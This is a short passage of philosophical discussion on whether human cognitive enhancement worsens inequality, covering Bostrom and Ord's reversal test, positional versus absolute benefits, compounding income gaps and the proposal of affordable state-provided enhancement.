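Bostrom and Ord also apply their test to this argument. If it would be bad for the rich to become cleverer, they ask, would it be good for them to suffer slight brain damage? Hardly anyone thinks so. They also ask whether the world would be better without expensive AIDS treatments that some patients can't get, and whether it would have been better if nobody had learned to read when only elites had schools.

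Whether enhancement would be good depends a lot on whether its benefits are positional, meaning that they come from being ahead of others. If a university has 1,000 places and every applicant becomes cleverer by the same amount, it still admits 1,000 people. But a cure for malaria helps a patient just as much however clever her neighbours are. Intelligence brings both kinds of benefit, so some of the first users' gains would leave other people worse off and some would spread to them.

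The test works less well for advantages that grow over time. Suppose enhanced families and everyone else started with equal incomes, but the enhanced families' incomes grew by 3 per cent a year and everyone else's by 1 per cent. The enhanced families would earn about 1.8 times as much after 30 years and about 7 times as much after 100. Someone could think that brain damage for the rich would be terrible and still object to a gap like that because of the political power it would bring.

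Bostrom and Ord suggest that governments provide enhancements at an affordable price. This is a better remedy than a ban if governments can pay for it, but it would do little for people in countries whose governments can't. Bronstein points out that many of the world's poor still lack protection from malaria, and doubts that anyone would invest much in de Grey's therapies if the poorest had to receive them first.
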